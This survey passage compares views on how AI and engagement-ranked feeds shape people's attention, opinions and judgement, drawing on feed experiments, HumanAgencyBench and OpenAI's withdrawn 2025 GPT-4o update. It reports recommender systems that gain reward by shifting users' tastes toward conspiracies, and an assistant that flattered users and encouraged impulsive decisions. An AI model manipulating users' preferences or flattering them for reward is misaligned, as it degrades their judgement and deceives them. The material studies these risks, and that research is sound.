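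Critics in the eighteenth century worried that novels caused reading addiction and immoral behaviour. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjusted children, and his work helped bring about restrictive laws, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. Orben thinks these episodes follow a cycle. The public worries about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory to carry over from the previous technology. Before they can offer much guidance, the public starts worrying about a newer technology and the cycle restarts.

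So many new media have provoked alarm that people who expect AI's influence to stay bounded can reasonably conclude that alarm is a poor guide to a medium's effects. Some fears about AI already look premature. By September 2025, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not materialised.

But Orben doesn't show that the earlier worries were wrong. In her account, they faded because society moved on to the next technology, not because research settled them. She also discusses David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that it is difficult and expensive to control. Radio is also not a close comparison, because every child heard the same crime drama, whereas an assistant can fit its reply to one child and answer her objections.

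### Evidence that would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, which researchers could test fairly directly. Hackenburg and colleagues come close to testing it with their fundraising experiment, in which AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Giving to charity costs the donor money, but she may be glad she gave, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. A finding that AI is much better than trained salespeople at getting people to buy bad pensions would refute it.

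If the wider view is right, people will be hardest to persuade on subjects they know well and have already taken sides on, and better models will add little influence outside the laboratory, where people can stop reading and hear from opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues found mixed evidence. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points rather than 7.0) but still substantial.

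A stronger test would randomly assign thousands of people to assistants with different political leanings and have them use the assistants normally for months, much as researchers altered Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 American election. If the groups' vote shares differed by several percentage points, and more capable assistants produced larger gaps, vigilance, competing messages and limited attention would not be containing the influence. Researchers would find it difficult to get informed consent without making participants unusually suspicious.

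The case for this view would be weaker if hospitals, courts or ministries let AI decisions stand without meaningful human review soon after capable systems became available. It would be weaker still if they later tried to resume making those decisions themselves and found that they no longer had the staff or skills.

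## The view that design and incentives decide the outcome

People who hold the third view think a system's effects depend less on its capability than on its design and how its developer makes money. Two video apps might predict equally well what someone will watch next. If one company earns money from every minute she watches and the other charges a monthly fee, the second has less reason to keep her watching.

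Some supporters of this view mainly criticise today's products, while others try to design better ones. The criticism starts with attention and predates the web.

### Attention as a scarce resource

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Herbert Simon argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information, he wrote, uses up the attention of the people who receive it, as rabbits use up lettuce.

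In extracts on the blog Conversable Economist (2015), Simon says that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends work out what a newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. He also argues that a new information system saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, recounts Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of news. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials could read any faster.

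Simon's test counts an agent that reads forty flat listings and passes on three as a good design, and a feed that always has another video as a bad one. But the test measures only how much reading a filter saves, not whose priorities the filter follows.

Firms that sell advertising have a reason to fail Simon's test. In *Blind Spot*, the Columbia law professor Tim Wu (2019) calls them "attention brokers" because they attract attention and resell it to advertisers. His book *The Attention Merchants* traces the business to the penny newspapers of the 1830s, according to a review in Inside Higher Ed. A newspaper can earn money from readers who buy its stories or from others who pay for those readers' attention. Wu said at Harvard's Shorenstein Center that he was concerned about an environment that draws people away from concentration and from one another for the sake of advertising.

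Newman (2026), in *Attention Capitalism*, reports that Meta and X get about 90% of their revenue from selling users' attention, and Google about 75%. Google has also paid Apple more than $20 billion a year for the attention of Apple's users. In 2016, American adults spent well over 700 billion hours on products that firms offer in exchange for attention, or nearly eight hours a day each. These figures show how strong the incentive to capture attention is, but not how much it changes what people think. Researchers have tested that effect by altering how feeds rank posts.

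John Newman, a law professor at the University of Memphis, blames choices by courts and regulators for this business and rejects the idea that technology or market forces made it inevitable. American regulators let Google buy YouTube without conditions, then let it use its dominance in search to steer people there. In disputes with creators, courts enforced YouTube's one-sided terms, treating them as a bargain while also reasoning that Google was providing a free service.

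Newman's account differs from Shoshana Zuboff's in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which he says depicts the field as lawless. If law helped to build the business, governments can change it, and he proposes taxing firms' sales of attention and setting hard limits on how much they may extract. But he studies American law, and the Chinese company ByteDance built a similar business with TikTok, which suggests American law is only part of the explanation.

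### Chatbots and the illusion of control

A design can also shift power without any advertising. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that presenting general-purpose AI as a conversation is not a neutral choice. A chatbot usually gives its user one answer where a search engine would list several sources, and she can't easily tell which perspectives the answer leaves out. She still seems to have a lot of control, since she can type anything, ask for changes and reject the result.

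Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether a clause in her lease is normal. A search might bring up conflicting advice from a tenants' group, a landlords' association and a law firm. The assistant gives one confident answer and offers to draft an email to the landlord. She feels in control because she chooses the next step, but the exchange gives her little reason to question the answer. Ghosh and colleagues add that references can make this worse, because users may assume that someone has already checked the answer.

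Fluent conversation can also lead people to trust a program when they have reason not to. Joseph Weizenbaum's therapist program ELIZA, from the 1960s, only matched patterns in what people typed, yet it gave users an impression of empathy even when they knew how it worked. Older tools left more of the reasoning visible. A spreadsheet shows its formulas, and someone comparing search results has to decide which source to believe, whereas a chatbot merges these steps into a single piece of prose.

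People don't always choose chatbots freely. Some workplaces encourage "tokenmaxxing", in which employees use as much AI as they can whether or not it improves their work. Ghosh and colleagues argue that as money and talent move into chatbots, the alternatives become harder to get.

Ghosh and colleagues support this argument with other people's studies and did not test the same model with and without a chat window, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the conversation itself. A search engine also makes hidden choices when it ranks its links, and an assistant will argue the landlord's side if the tenant asks it to. They accept that chat helps language learners and people with certain disabilities, but object to making it the default for almost everything.

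Some people who hold this view want developers to build more AI tools that aren't chatbots. Someone designing a poster could learn how the software responds by moving sliders and watching the layout change, instead of asking a chatbot for a better version. They also want developers to split AI into components with defined inputs and outputs. A hospital could then inspect or replace a component that performed badly and keep the rest.

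Chatbots could offer several answers to questions that have no single right one, and show the sources behind each. Governments could favour such designs when they buy software, and could pay for computing power that doesn't depend on a few companies. Ghosh and colleagues consider this public investment necessary because better-designed tools would reproduce many of the same harms if they still ran on infrastructure controlled by a few companies.

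Moving away from a chat interface doesn't always give people more control. An agent such as one of OpenAI's dots may show its user fewer intermediate steps than a chat does.

### Designing for what people value

In a lecture for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that the current direction of AI threatens human agency by automating too much and limiting the decisions people make for themselves. He connected this to the growing emphasis on analytical skills and college education, which he thinks has contributed to the gaps in income, status and political voice between workers with and without degrees. But he argued that AI could strengthen agency if it developed differently.

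For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer could use an assistant to understand her lease well enough to negotiate over it. An agent that negotiated for her without explaining anything might get her the same rent, but she would be no better prepared for the next dispute.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that making an AI system do what its operator or user intends isn't enough if the institutions around it have other goals. Someone might join a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommender system tracks this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and investors as quarterly revenue. The company and its investors can each respond sensibly to their own metric while nobody measures connection.

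Some people who hold this view think part of the problem is how engineers represent what people want. Records of people's choices, like click-based rewards, don't separate interest from addiction. Written principles leave too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts.

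Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would also represent why people care about something and how their values fit together. In an early example by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants first gave answers such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible. After reflection, they considered things like whether she could talk to a mentor she trusted.

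The participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value over another in that situation, and an algorithm used their judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This doesn't show that an assistant built this way would leave people better off, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

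### Measuring support for agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how well 25 language models supported human agency, which they define as the capacity to wilfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. For each of six behaviours, they used a language model to write messages from imaginary users and kept 500 varied ones.

| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
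|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A question that leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice between an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and a conventional benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A detailed paragraph with one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request that the assistant make a major life decision | 39.2% |
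| Encourage learning | A request for guidance that doesn't give away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the assistant take on a role such as boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

A second language model scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. In one test, a statistics student wanted to know why a measure of fit fell as she added variables to her analysis, but asked the assistant not to explain it directly. One model replied with a question about what the measure penalised and suggested an experiment with random variables, and scored ten. Another explained the answer directly and scored zero.

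The results give the design view some support. On social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but the newer and more capable Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Developers also made different trade-offs. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at leaving users' unusual values alone.

On asking clarifying questions, however, twelve older models scored below 10%, while the latest models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored between 62% and 81%. Some kinds of support may therefore come with greater capability, or with training methods the companies share.

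All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The test covers only single messages in English, so it would miss influence that builds up over months. It also scores an assistant's replies without measuring their effect on the reader. People disagree about what good support looks like. When 468 people rated some of the replies, the scoring model's ratings were closer to their average than an individual rater's typically were to the average of the others. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

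### Whether restrained products can survive

Competition may put companies that show restraint at a disadvantage. If one company trains its assistant to turn down requests for companionship, lonely users might switch to an assistant that accepts them. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that incentives of some kind may explain why developers stopped building models that kept social boundaries, though they don't know what happened inside the companies.

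Edelman and colleagues share some of Kulveit's worry about institutions that no longer need people's work. They propose that AI-enabled intermediaries negotiate with an assistant company on behalf of thousands of users. The intermediary would pay the company according to how much the users benefited, judged by the users' own values, which could make restraint profitable. But someone would have to measure the benefit, and the company would have an incentive to inflate it. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar problem in education, where political pressure for higher test scores crowds out the goal of producing creative, well-rounded citizens. They leave open how to measure benefits without encouraging manipulation.

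If competition set every company's incentives and nobody could change them, the third view would lead to much the same future as gradual disempowerment. The hopes of its more optimistic supporters therefore depend on voters, regulators or large customers having enough power to change how companies make money. Newman's history gives some reason to think they do, because governments and courts helped create the present incentives. Changing those incentives now would be harder, since the companies that benefit from them are much richer than they were when Google bought YouTube.

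Users may also prefer the more engaging product, sometimes for good reasons. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know her question is ambiguous and still want an immediate answer based on a few guesses. She isn't giving up her agency if she skips the clarifying questions because she has a meeting in two minutes. But someone who watches one more video at midnight may be giving up hers if she has decided many times to stop.

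Simon's father taught him never to sign anything in front of a salesman. Software could help people follow rules like that, for instance by letting a user decide in the morning when her feed should stop at night. She would then be setting the limit herself, rather than having a designer decide what was good for her. But a company that earns money from every extra minute of use has little reason to make such a setting easy to find, so this approach still depends on incentives.

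### Who decides what is good for users

A designer who builds an assistant to support users' agency also influences them. HumanAgencyBench, for example, treats an assistant as reducing a user's agency if it agrees to be her boyfriend. A housebound woman who enjoys such a relationship might think the designers are overruling her. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on such judgements and that people may change their minds about which relationships are appropriate.

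Edelman and colleagues answer that designers can specify the structure of values without choosing their content, much as grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says. This is only partly convincing. Their approach filters out slogans and goals that are a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth, and somebody has to decide what counts as a slogan. In the abortion example, a devout participant could reasonably insist that obedience to scripture is her value and that there is nothing deeper. An interviewer who keeps asking what she really cares about may be changing her values as well as recording them.

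Still, every design influences its users. Even an assistant that does whatever its users ask will reinforce their passing impulses, and its developer chose to build it that way. Designers can reduce this influence by letting people see and change the defaults, but most people leave them as they are, so whoever sets them will retain a good deal of influence.

### Seven disputed questions

The three views lead to different predictions about what happens as AI becomes more capable. Few of their supporters discuss all seven questions below, so some predictions extend their arguments to subjects they haven't addressed.

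| Question | Influence grows until people no longer steer | Influence stays bounded | Design and incentives decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do feeds ranked for engagement change attention and opinion? | Better predictions hold people for longer and gradually change what they believe and want | Feeds can take up more time, but opinions on familiar subjects barely move | Effects change when a platform ranks for something else, even if its predictions are equally good |
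| Do assistants weaken personal judgement? | People check less as answers improve, and lose the skill of checking | People keep checking where they know the subject or have a lot at stake | Assistants that show alternatives support judgement, while those trained for approval weaken it |
| Is more capable AI more persuasive? | Yes, and people's resistance doesn't keep up | Gains shrink, and are small where people can stop reading or hear from opponents | Training for persuasion matters more than general capability |
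| What culture gets made? | AI work displaces human work, and human audiences matter less | Audiences keep paying for human work, and tastes change slowly | Creators and AI systems produce whatever platforms rank highly and pay for |
| Do language models narrow language, ideas and values? | Yes, and the effect compounds as models train on AI-written text | People pick up phrases but mostly keep their ideas and values | Narrowing depends on training and on whether products offer varied answers |
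| Does machine autonomy reduce human agency? | Yes, because people delegate more until they can't take decisions back | Only slowly, because laws and professions keep people in charge of important decisions | It depends on which decisions need a person's approval and whether she can reverse them |
| Would self-improving AI extend this influence? | Yes, because change outpaces people's ability to respond | Much less than capability grows, because many limits lie outside the systems | It depends on who sets the successors' goals and who can check them |

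## Whether feeds ranked for engagement change attention and opinion

After a social media app gathers candidate posts for a user, it scores each one. A model predicts how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, share it or keep watching. The app multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes two real feeds ranked for engagement. In April 2023, Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or stay on it for at least two minutes. In December 2021, TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

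Suppose a platform measures engagement only by replies and likes. One post is an angry claim about a plan to clear a forest, and another is a photograph of an owl that lives there. A user is more likely to reply to the claim and more likely to like the photograph.

| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score if a reply counts 10 and a like 1 | Score if a reply counts 0.5 and a like 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
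| A, the angry claim | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| B, the owl | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

When a reply counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 10 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05, or 1.05, and ranks well above the owl. The owl ranks above A once a reply counts for less than 0.875 of a like. The predictions are the same in both cases, so only the weights change the order. A more capable model would predict replies more accurately, but it would still put angry claims at the top if they attract replies and the company gives replies a heavy weight.

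A 2018 Facebook update gave more weight to comments, shares and reactions, and less to interactions with strangers and small pages (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*).

### How a system can gain by changing its users

A system that plans several posts ahead can sometimes get more clicks by changing what a user likes. For example, an app might show someone five videos in a row. If they are all about cooking, she clicks on each with probability 0.5, for an average of 2.5 clicks. Suppose the app instead shows her videos about a conspiracy theory. She clicks on the first with probability only 0.4, but seeing it makes her more interested in the subject, which raises the probability to 0.7 for each of the next four. The average is then 0.4 + 4 × 0.7, or 3.2 clicks.

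Software that maximises only the next click would show the viewer the cooking clip, but software that maximises total clicks would show her the conspiracy theory, even if nobody at the company wanted to make her more interested in conspiracies.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) argues that a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. For example, it might narrow readers' interests or drive away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. The same incentive can arise when developers train a system on human feedback, as they do with assistants.

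Krueger and colleagues found that rewarding a system only for immediate results, such as the next click, can fail to prevent it from adopting longer-term strategies. Simple programs that learned only from immediate reward almost never sacrificed reward now to gain more later. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best regularly replace the worst fifth. Programs that happened to make the sacrifice did better over time, so the strategy spread, even though each program still learned only from immediate reward.

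Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one that brings users back most often. They could therefore end up with a feed that changes people's tastes, even though they didn't design it to.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders on simulated users. The far-sighted one, which used reinforcement learning, scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. When the researchers rescored the same choices by the users' initial tastes, the short-sighted system scored 1.99 and the far-sighted one −0.08. The far-sighted system's users had therefore come to enjoy items they would have got nothing from at the start.

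Carroll and colleagues also trained a far-sighted system with a penalty for moving people away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. Its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% less than without the penalty. That would be a large loss for a company that sells advertising. The researchers accept that the penalty is also crude, because it discourages some harmless changes. For example, it could discourage a music app from introducing a listener to jazz, even though she might be grateful for it.

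Both groups of researchers designed their simulations so that the software could change users, so the results show that the incentive can work but not how strongly it affects real people. YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and the method has improved the performance of real systems. But when Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had measured how much unwanted change in preferences it caused in practice. The field experiments on feeds don't isolate this incentive either, because they measure how a feed affects people regardless of why the software chose its posts.

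### Position, time and concentration

Moving a post down a page makes people less likely to choose it, even when they don't think its position matters. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, each with ten posts. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they would like to read. Different people saw the same posts in different positions, so the researchers could separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

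A post's odds of being picked fell by about 40% when it moved from the top to between sixth and tenth place. If 20% of people would pick a post at the top, about 13% would pick it lower down. Yet 94% of participants said they had chosen by content, and only 27 people, or 4.6%, mentioned position. Ranking changed which posts they paid attention to, but they didn't consider the higher posts more relevant, more trustworthy or better made.

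D'Ignazi and colleagues found a similar effect with lists of ten news articles. People were about 9% more likely to click an article for each step it moved up the list, so they were roughly twice as likely to click the top article as an equally appealing one at the bottom. Both experiments used short lists that people could look through in a minute or two. Position probably matters more in a real feed, which can put a post so far down that hardly anyone scrolls to it.

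In randomised experiments at Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, people also spent more time on the platform when their feed was ranked by engagement than when it was chronological.

People may spend more time on a feed without becoming less able to concentrate. Someone who spends an extra ten minutes on X has ten fewer minutes to read her book, but she may concentrate on it just as well. To test whether feeds weaken concentration, researchers would have to assign people to different feeds for several weeks and then measure how long they can focus on something else.

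### What people click on and what they say they want

If people clicked only on what they valued, ranking a feed for engagement would also rank it by value. Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

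The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation measures how much the members of a group typically differ. If 100 tweets were ranked from calmest to angriest, an increase of 0.47 would move the middle tweet up roughly 18 places. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the selected tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. They felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

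Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm chose. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline from the tweets people said they most wanted to see, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's side. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make feeds both calmer and more one-sided. People may also give the answer they think reflects well on them. Someone who says she wants fewer angry tweets might miss them if they disappeared, but she might equally want to break the habit of reading them.

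D'Ignazi and colleagues studied how one group's clicks and likes change what everyone else sees. They showed people ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, and asked them to open one. Participants could then say whether they would like or share it. In a first experiment with 432 people, those with strong left- or right-wing views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30% to 40% for moderates and centrists.

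In a second experiment, 1,534 people used lists whose order depended on what earlier participants did. Some lists were the same for everyone and counted only clicks. Others used data only from people on the reader's political side, and someone who liked or shared an article counted 101 times as much towards its rank as someone who only opened it. On these lists, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20%, mainly replacing clicks on centrist news. Likes from the most politically committed users moved the extreme articles up the list, and less committed users then clicked on them because they were near the top.

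This experiment measured what people read, not whether it changed their minds. The weight of 101 was also extreme, and the researchers changed personalisation and the reward for likes together. Their simulations suggest that each has an effect, and that personalisation matters more for the gap between left and right.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election provide the best evidence that feeds don't change opinions much. Academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. Related experiments reduced reshared posts, showed people less from sources that shared their politics, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, and none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political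 attitudes. The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw, and it led them to use the platforms less.

These results fit the view that AI's influence stays bounded, but they come from people who had already been using ranked feeds. If a feed had changed someone's opinions years earlier, turning it off for a few months might not reverse that.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, measured the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment switched some users in each direction.

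| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on, in percentage points | Effect of turning it off, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
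| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant. Turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined measure of views about policy and current events. In a line of 100 people from most liberal to most conservative, the person in the middle would move about five places. Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people supported or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other.

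X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts than the chronological feed did. Posts by news organisations made up 11% of the ranked feed, compared with 27% of the chronological one. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the only reason the algorithm favours conservative posts.

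Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off didn't reverse its effects because people kept following accounts they had found through it. For example, someone who starts following a conservative activist after seeing him in the ranked feed will still see his posts if she switches to the chronological feed. After the experiment, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had kept it off.

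This would also explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, but the experiment tested it only partly. No participant turned the algorithm on for the first time and then off again. The researchers compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had kept the default, and these groups could differ in ways that affect how easily they change their minds. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the difference in results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could still explain some of it.

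The results count against the strongest version of the bounded view, in which feeds barely affect what people think. A few weeks of ordinary use changed opinions about current events. But party loyalty didn't change, and the shifts in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages. This is roughly what we would expect from Mercier's account of how people judge new information.

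### Changing what the algorithm promotes

X's ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show which kinds of posts affect users. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's exposure to one kind of post. They recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 American election and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. They used a language model to check political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

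After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. A week later, people who saw fewer of them felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people whose feeds hadn't changed. People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. On the long-term trend, Americans' feelings towards the other party take about three years to cool by that much.

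Most participants (74%) noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, but the survey afterwards showed no such difference. The results for warmth are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for people who saw fewer hostile posts ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

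Reducing hostile posts had no statistically significant effect on how much time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Platforms might therefore be able to make feeds less hostile without losing much business, although a larger experiment could still find a small loss.

Stray and colleagues ran that larger experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave some of the 9,386 participants one of five alternative rankings and left the others' feeds unchanged. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

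On average, the alternative rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. In a line of 100 people from least to most polarised, that would move the person in the middle by about one place. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own.

An effect this small, on one of ten main outcomes, would be weak evidence on its own. But all five rankings reduced polarisation at least slightly, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different method. Demoting insults and outrage reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations and adding news reduced it by 0.044, the largest reductions of the five.

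The alternative rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. So X's own ranking doesn't seem to have been the best even for keeping people on the site. Users of the alternative rankings also reported slightly worse experiences, especially if they saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

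The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. It also couldn't change what anyone else saw or posted. If a platform adopted one of these rankings for everybody, creators might adapt to it, and people might share calmer posts with one another. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect in that case, which is plausible but untested.

These two experiments support the view that design matters, because both changed a feed's effects without improving its predictions about users. They also show one way more capable AI could help, since language models have only recently made it practical to judge the tone of every post in a live feed. A platform could use the same ability to find the posts that would make each user angriest, so the effect depends largely on what the platform has the model look for.

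### Laws on addictive feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict what they call addictive feeds. Under these laws, a platform needs a parent's consent before giving a child a feed that selects posts using data about the child. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law in federal court as a restriction on speech.

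The experiment on X suggests that a right to turn off the algorithm may achieve less than its supporters hope. X already offered a chronological feed in 2023, and most participants had stayed with the default algorithmic one. Those who turned the algorithm off for seven weeks kept their opinions. If early exposure has lasting effects, the feed new users start with matters more than the option to switch later.

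New York and California do change the starting point, but only for children. The participants in the X experiment were adults with an average age of about fifty, so it is weak evidence of how a fourteen-year-old would respond. The two state laws also define an addictive feed by its use of personal data, not by what the ranking rewards, so a platform could still show every child the same list of posts with the most replied-to at the top. In simulations by D'Ignazi and colleagues, rewarding likes and shares made people's reading more extreme even without personalisation, though less than when combined with it.

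### An experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments tested whether better predictions give a feed more influence, the main point on which the three views disagree. A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to one of four feeds for a year. One would be chronological. Two would rank posts for engagement, one with an old prediction model and the other with the best available. The fourth would use the best model to rank posts by how likely people are to say later that they were worth their time.

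If influence grows with capability, the better engagement model should change opinions and hold attention more than the old one. If influence stays bounded, both models should have similar, small effects. If design determines influence, the largest difference should be between the two feeds that use the better model, because they would predict equally well but rank for different goals.

Halfway through, the platform could move some people from the ranked feeds to the chronological one. That would show whether the effects last after the switch, and whether they last only in people who had followed new accounts. The researchers would also need to include phones and test people's concentration away from the app. To capture how friends and creators respond, they could assign whole towns or schools to the same feed instead of individuals.

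A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would require many more. Such numbers are small for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but outside researchers would struggle to recruit so many people, and they can't replace a platform's prediction model with an older one. So a company would have to agree to the experiment or a regulator would have to require it, and the researchers would need the right to publish whatever they found.

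## Whether assistants weaken or support personal judgement

People mostly open a feed to find something to look at, but they often ask an assistant what to believe or do. Its answers could weaken their judgement in two ways. Developers may reward answers that please people, which makes the advice worse. Or the advice may be good enough that people stop thinking problems through for themselves. Making answers more accurate would help with the first problem but could worsen the second.

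### How ratings can reward flattery

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she threw away her flatmate's food and asks whether she was wrong. During training, the model might produce two answers to a question like this, one suggesting that she apologise and the other telling her she was only keeping the kitchen clean. If people prefer the second answer, the preference model will score similar ones highly.

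Raters can reward flattery without meaning to. They can check a date or a sum, but a quarrel between flatmates has no established right answer to check against, and they have heard only one side of it.

Developers use other rewards as well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe or liked by users. As with a feed, the outcome depends heavily on how they are weighted. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a second reward, based on users' ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but the flattering one scores higher overall once the second reward has more than half the weight of the main one.

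### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed.

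The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and relied on the users' reactions. User trials like this are poor at detecting sycophancy, because users tend to like a sycophantic model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first explanation, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold a release back because of the model's behaviour even when users liked the model.

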